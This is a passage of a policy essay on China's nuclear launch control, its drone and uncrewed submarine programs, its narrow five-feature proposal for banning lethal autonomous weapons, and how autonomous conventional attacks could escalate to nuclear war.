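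Washington dealt with the danger to its leaders mainly by trusting people. Blair calls the American arrangement a doomsday machine with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". Senior commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were nuclear explosions on American soil, conditions much like Perimeter's. By Blair's account, Eisenhower began these arrangements and they lasted until at least the mid-1980s.

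The United States also automated the execution of orders. In 1968 its air force introduced a system for sending launch messages to the country's nuclear forces. A person had to start the system, but it could then deliver the order even if an attack destroyed the command centers.

The US government has been much less willing to let machines decide. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led the air force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would have a nuclear role. Some analysts disagree. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 proposal by Lowther and McGiffin that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to maintain deterrence. The US government has since promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, in more detail than China has.

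The United States keeps warheads on missiles and has also promised human control, so such a promise does not require storing warheads separately, as China does. China's separate storage is also not good evidence that it would keep such a promise.

During the Cold War, the United States relied on its officers, while the Soviet Union, which trusted its officers less, came closer to automatic retaliation. This comparison also gives no support to the idea that leaders who distrust officers will distrust machines. Two cases cannot prove that distrust encourages automation, and Horowitz offers a different explanation, that Americans were more confident their forces would survive. He points to Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as a sign that Russia is still more willing to delegate to machines.

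### What carries over to China

The Soviet example suggests that where China keeps its warheads now is not a reliable guide to whether it will give machines a role in launch decisions. Soviet warheads were also mostly in central depots in the early 1960s, yet about twenty years later Soviet officials were discussing fully automatic retaliation. China's no-first-use pledge is not a safeguard against automation either. The Soviet Union made such a pledge in 1982, shortly before it tested Perimeter, and a state that plans only to retaliate has a strong interest in making sure that it can.

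China differs from the Soviet Union in ways that suggest greater caution. It has kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles for about sixty years, while the Soviet Union stopped doing so for its silo missiles within about a decade of building its first intercontinental missiles. Complexity partly explains the early Soviet arrangement, but not why China still stores its warheads separately. Soviet leaders also had a procedure for granting launch authority in advance during a crisis, and China has no publicly known equivalent.

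Other differences from the Soviet case make a Chinese dead hand more plausible. China's arsenal is a small fraction of the Soviet one at its peak, so its leaders have more reason to fear that one attack could destroy most of it. China also has more of the necessary technology than Soviet designers had. Cunningham reports that the Chinese armed forces began building a network to detect nuclear explosions in 1974 and linked its reporting centers to the commission during the 1980s. That network and an automated command system are the main components of a dead hand, and China has had both for some time. No public evidence suggests that China has connected them for this purpose.

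The Soviet decision against automatic launch is a better guide to what Beijing would do than Beijing's distrust of its officers. Soviet leaders rejected automatic launch at least partly because they might not have been able to stop the machine. Chinese leaders would probably have the same objection, since they have put strict control ahead of the survival of their missiles. Xi's interest in control is a good reason to expect him to keep the launch decision for himself while he is alive and in contact with his forces. It gives him no reason to keep people in the steps below him, and if he doubts their loyalty, he has a reason to take people out of some of those steps.

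It is less clear what Xi would want to happen after his death. Unlike an officer with authority to retaliate in his place, a machine could not become a rival while he was still alive. But he would have to trust the engineers who built it and the officers who guarded it. For decades China has apparently given neither an officer nor a machine this authority and accepted that an attack on its leaders might leave its missiles unused. If its leaders changed their minds, outsiders might not find out. The Soviet Union had to fire rockets to test Perimeter, and American intelligence saw them, but China could test a link between its blast detectors and its command network without launching anything.

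## Autonomy in China's conventional forces and its position on autonomous weapons

Xi Jinping might let a machine decide to sink a ship even if he never lets one order a nuclear launch. How China guards its warheads is evidence of its approach to military autonomy in general only if Beijing treats its conventional weapons the same way. The weapons it is building and its diplomats' positions in arms talks suggest that it does not.

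### Four Chinese systems

On September 3, 2025, China paraded uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles through Beijing. The parade proved little about their autonomy because spectators could not see their software. Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 is somewhat better, though much of it comes from state media or from people promoting a product.

The GJ-11 is a stealthy uncrewed aircraft designed to carry bombs. In November 2025 China's air force released a film of one flying with a J-20 fighter and a J-16D jamming aircraft. The film is good evidence that the GJ-11 flies and some evidence that it can keep formation with crewed aircraft. Chinese state media have suggested that the second crew member in the two-seat J-20 could direct such drones. That person would be close enough to approve an attack, but the air force has not said whether it would require human approval.

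In January 2026, a state television program about work at the National University of Defense Technology reported a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. According to the program, the drones coordinate among themselves and can keep operating when an enemy jams their links. It is unclear whether the soldier would have to approve each attack.

The September parade also included the AJX002, an uncrewed submarine that outside analysts estimated to be 18 to 20 meters long. Some think it may lay mines. Like China's missile submarines, it has little radio contact underwater, so it has to navigate and avoid obstacles on its own for long periods. Its commanders could require a new order before it attacks, but it would then have to come near the surface to receive one.

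Planning software is the closest of these examples to a commander's own work. In October 2025, Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a planning system on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The researchers said it could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, while human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the planners only about 17 seconds per scenario, so the comparison makes the software look better than it is. However, the military's requests for bids show that it wants such tools.

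| System | What the machine does | What a person decides | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 aircraft | Flies and keeps formation | The mission, and probably each attack | Parade and an air force film |
| Swarm of 200 drones | Coordinates and chooses routes | The launch and the mission; approval of targets is unclear | Test reported by state television |
| AJX002 submarine | Navigates underwater | The mission before departure; authority to attack is unclear | Parade |
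| DeepSeek planning system | Compares scenarios | Which plan to follow | Developers' claim |

China is not publicly known to have used any of these systems in an attack. They are reasonable evidence that its armed forces want machines to move, coordinate and make recommendations with little supervision, but much weaker evidence that China would let a machine choose whom to kill, the decision that matters most in the arms talks.

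### What China would ban

Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

Chinese diplomats set out their position in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). They proposed to divide autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which states would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

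1. **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, setting or target.
5. **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

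China wrote that states could consider a treaty against weapons with all five features, modeled on the existing ban on blinding lasers. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University, calls this a "remarkably narrow line" in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He finds that China kept requiring all five through the 2025 talks, and that this requirement leaves room for weapons a person supervises without approving each target.

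The 200-drone swarm shows how much room this leaves. Suppose a soldier sends the swarm to destroy armored vehicles within a marked area, and the drones choose and attack vehicles without asking him. Suppose also that engineers locked the software before launch and that jamming has cut his contact with the drones.

| Feature | Does the swarm have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes |
| Autonomy | Arguable, since a person set the task but has no part in carrying it out |
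| Impossibility of termination | Arguable; the soldier could stop it before the jamming began but cannot now |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, because it attacks only one type of target in one area |
| Evolution | No, because it does not learn during the mission |

The ban would not cover the swarm, even if every drone killed people whom no human had seen. It would apply only to weapons that both attack indiscriminately and develop abilities their designers had not foreseen, and the swarm would do neither. Few commanders would want a weapon that did both, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting the ban.

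China described its list as open to additions. But if a weapon must have every listed feature to be unacceptable, adding a sixth feature would only narrow the ban.

China's proposal sets stricter conditions for acceptable autonomous weapons than critics sometimes acknowledge. These weapons can be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war. The jammed swarm would not be acceptable because the soldier cannot suspend it, but it would not meet the proposal's definition of unacceptable either. The same may be true of an armed submarine out of radio contact.

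China could close this gap by requiring a weapon to stop attacking when it loses contact, but it does not propose that in its working paper. It would let each country choose measures suited to its situation, and it warns that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defense. A government could promise permanent human control and still decide for itself that a jammed drone swarm met the promise, perhaps because a person had approved the mission or the drones would run out of fuel within an hour.

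Outsiders could not easily check China's legal reviews of new weapons. China has joined a treaty that requires these reviews, but Mako notes that it discloses very little about them. The major military powers generally also disclose very little about theirs.

The working paper also divides an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action. China argued that autonomy at some of these stages need not make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern if its autonomy plays no part in killing. This distinction is sensible for a drone that only takes photographs, but it works less well for one that sends them straight to a program that ranks targets, because an error in observation then becomes an error in the attack.

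### The 2026 talks

China supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons but does not want negotiations to begin yet. In October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said they should begin "when the conditions are mature", after governments had agreed on what they were regulating. The next month, China abstained on a UN resolution calling for urgent work on a treaty. The resolution was backed by 156 countries, while the United States and Russia voted against it. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported that support was still high in a later vote.

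In its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the convention that same month, China called for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns but did not offer a new definition. The paper gave more space to clearing landmines.

In 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts ended a three-year effort to draft elements of a possible agreement. Its working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The 200-drone swarm would fit that description if it did not need approval for each target, whether or not it was indiscriminate or able to learn. The description defined which weapons the group was discussing but not which ones states should ban.

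At the group's meeting in March, the number of countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the United States refused to accept the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". China has used "human control" in its own statements for years. If Beijing can decide what the phrase means, it gives up less by accepting it than Washington would, but China was still more accommodating than the United States on this point.

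The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it. It also quoted Lex International, a Geneva funding group, which named the United States, Russia, India and Israel, but not China, among the main opponents of treaty negotiations.

Diplomats discussed the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the agreed elements required human judgment and control and specified how people should exercise them. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its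 own form of human control.

In a statement of only a few sentences, China's delegate welcomed the report and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for further work. By joining the consensus, China accepted language on human control that was not tied to its five features. But the elements are not binding, and the experts had agreed on them without deciding whether they would become a treaty.

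The review conference in Geneva ended on November 21 with a softened agreement to continue talks for two more years, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Governments aim to develop regulations by 2028 but made no firm commitment to limit autonomous weapons. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

This outcome suits China, which can support a treaty in principle while others take the blame for delay and its armed forces keep developing the weapons. That doesn't prove China is insincere, because a government that really wanted agreed definitions first would have behaved in much the same way. China's abstention was also less hostile to a treaty than the American and Russian votes.

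China's diplomats have said openly that they expect armies to use more AI. Shen Jian evidently saw no conflict between this and human control of weapons. He called for human control in the same June 2026 speech in which he described the military use of AI as an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

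### Why a leader might treat the two differently

Autonomy in China's conventional forces need not conflict with human control of its nuclear launch decisions. Launching a nuclear missile and attacking a truck with a drone differ in almost every way that affects whether a leader can practically reserve the decision for himself.

| | Nuclear launch | Drone attack on a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The survival of the country | Usually a few lives and a vehicle |
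| Reversibility | Nobody can recall the missile or undo the enemy's response | The deaths are permanent, but commanders can halt further attacks and correct the software |
| Number of weapons | About 620 warheads | Potentially many thousands of drones |
| Speed | Minutes for a launch on warning; hours or days for later retaliation | Seconds, before the truck moves |
| Jamming | Surviving forces can wait for another channel or a messenger | A drone that waits may miss the target or run out of power |

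A single soldier would struggle to supervise 200 drones closely. If each drone found a possible target once every ten minutes, he would receive 20 requests a minute and have three seconds for each, enough to approve it but hardly enough to examine it. A commander who wanted a person to judge every target would need many more soldiers or far fewer drones, and would still lose the drones' help whenever jamming cut the link.

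Mistakes also have different consequences with conventional and nuclear weapons. If software chose the wrong target in 1 percent of a force's 500 daily attacks, the force would attack five wrong targets a day. Some of these attacks could be war crimes or kill the force's own soldiers. A ruthless government might still accept that error rate if its officers made as many mistakes or if the drones were winning the battle. No government could accept a 1 percent chance that a nuclear launch order was a mistake.

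Because China plans to retaliate late, it has given up fairly little by controlling its nuclear weapons centrally. Controlling every drone centrally in a war over Taiwan might cause it to lose. The same risk-averse leader could therefore keep nuclear launch decisions in Beijing and leave drone decisions to software, even if he did not trust machines more than officers in general.

Conventional missiles fall between these extremes, because the commission releases them and regional commanders then direct them. If China treated its drones the same way, its leaders would decide when to begin a campaign and leave the choice of individual targets to officers, software or both.

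### The case that Party control discourages autonomy

The opposing view is that China's political system is hostile to independent action by anyone in uniform, whatever the weapon. Commanders share authority with political commissars, and Party committees make important decisions collectively. Xi's removal of so many generals also gives officers good reason to wait for instructions. A military that restricts its officers this way would probably not let drones act independently.

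Even if Beijing approved of highly autonomous weapons and China acquired them, cautious officers might rarely use them autonomously. An officer who let a drone swarm choose its own targets might have to answer for it if the swarm sank a fishing boat. He could protect himself by requiring a person to approve every attack, even where regulations did not, and by leaving the swarm on the ground if he expected jamming.

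But the Party's desire for control can also be a reason to use autonomous weapons. Since about 2015, Chinese military newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. A leader who believes this may prefer software that applies headquarters' rules the same way everywhere. A drone that attacks only the targets on Beijing's list acts without supervision but remains under Beijing's political control, and it has none of the personal ambitions that could lead a general to threaten the Party.

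This works only while the program does what its designers intended. Software that learns, or is used in a situation nobody planned for, may do something that no one in Beijing chose. Chinese officials listed "evolution" among the five features, which suggests that they recognize this danger, although they proposed to ban it only in combination with the other four.

So Party control gives more reason to expect humans to make decisions at the start of an operation, and whenever its purpose changes, than to expect a person to approve each target. It probably slows the use of autonomous weapons but does not rule it out. Chinese exercises would provide better evidence if observers could learn what units do with their drones after losing contact with headquarters.

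### What counts as a major military action

Bessent did not define "major military actions" in his account of the Shenzhen agreement, and the two governments could reasonably define the term by scale, target or consequence.

A rule requiring human approval for large-scale operations would cover an invasion or blockade of Taiwan, or a large missile attack on American bases. No government is likely to leave such a decision to software, so the rule would forbid almost nothing. A leader could also satisfy it with one approval on the first day of a war. Machines could then choose thousands of targets over the following weeks, because each attack would be a small part of an operation that a human had begun.

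A definition based on targets would be broader. The two governments could require a person to approve any attack on the other's crewed warships, national leaders, satellites or nuclear forces, however few weapons it involved. Soldiers and engineers could apply this rule more easily than one based on scale, but only if the software could recognize the protected targets.

A definition based on consequences best matches what leaders worry about, but nobody can apply it reliably in advance. For example, an uncrewed Chinese boat programmed to keep foreign vessels out of a patch of the South China Sea could fire on a Philippine coast guard ship. The attack would involve little force and a small ship, but the United States has a defense treaty with the Philippines, and within a day the presidents of two nuclear powers might be deciding whether to fight.

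### How a conventional attack could become nuclear

The case for delegating conventional decisions depends on their consequences staying limited. Some decisions would have wider consequences, because nuclear and conventional forces operate in the same seas and share radars and sometimes missiles.

The danger is probably greatest underwater. Suppose China sent armed uncrewed submarines into a wartime patrol zone with orders to sink enemy submarines, and one sank an American submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Its software might have been unable to tell that submarine from an attack submarine. Washington would have to consider whether China had begun to destroy American nuclear forces, while Beijing might not yet know about the attack. Chinese leaders could not honestly deny ordering it until they had heard from their own submarine.

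Radars and satellites pose a similar problem. A program used to find ways to weaken American air defenses might rank a large radar highly because it guides interceptors. If the same radar also warned of nuclear attack, destroying it would leave American leaders with less information just when they most feared a launch. The program's choice could be disastrous even if it met the criteria its designers set.

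American drones could create the same danger for China. Drones hunting conventional DF-26 launchers could hit one carrying a nuclear warhead, and Beijing might then decide that its no-first-use pledge no longer applied. Xi would have little time to find out whether an American general or a computer program had selected the target, and he might not believe the answer.

Small chances accumulate when machines make many decisions. Take again a force that makes 500 autonomous attacks a day, and suppose that 1 in 10,000 hits something that belongs to an enemy's nuclear forces. In a 30-day war the force would make 15,000 attacks, and the chance of at least one such hit would be

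1 − (1 − 0.0001)^15,000 ≈ 0.78

Most of these hits would probably not lead to nuclear war. If 1 in 100 did, the risk over the month would be about 1.5 percent. The figures are invented, but they show how an error rate that a drone unit would consider excellent could be far too high for a national leader.

A leadership that centralizes nuclear decisions because of their consequences has the same reason to centralize some conventional ones. It could keep autonomous weapons away from certain areas, forbid them to attack submarines, or require a person to approve any attack on a radar or missile launcher. Each rule would make the weapons less useful, especially under jamming. The rules would also depend on intelligence about where the other side keeps its nuclear forces, and both countries try hard to hide those locations.

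The Central Military Commission's control over conventional missiles suggests that Chinese leaders already understand the problem. They have not said publicly whether similar controls apply to armed drones and uncrewed submarines.
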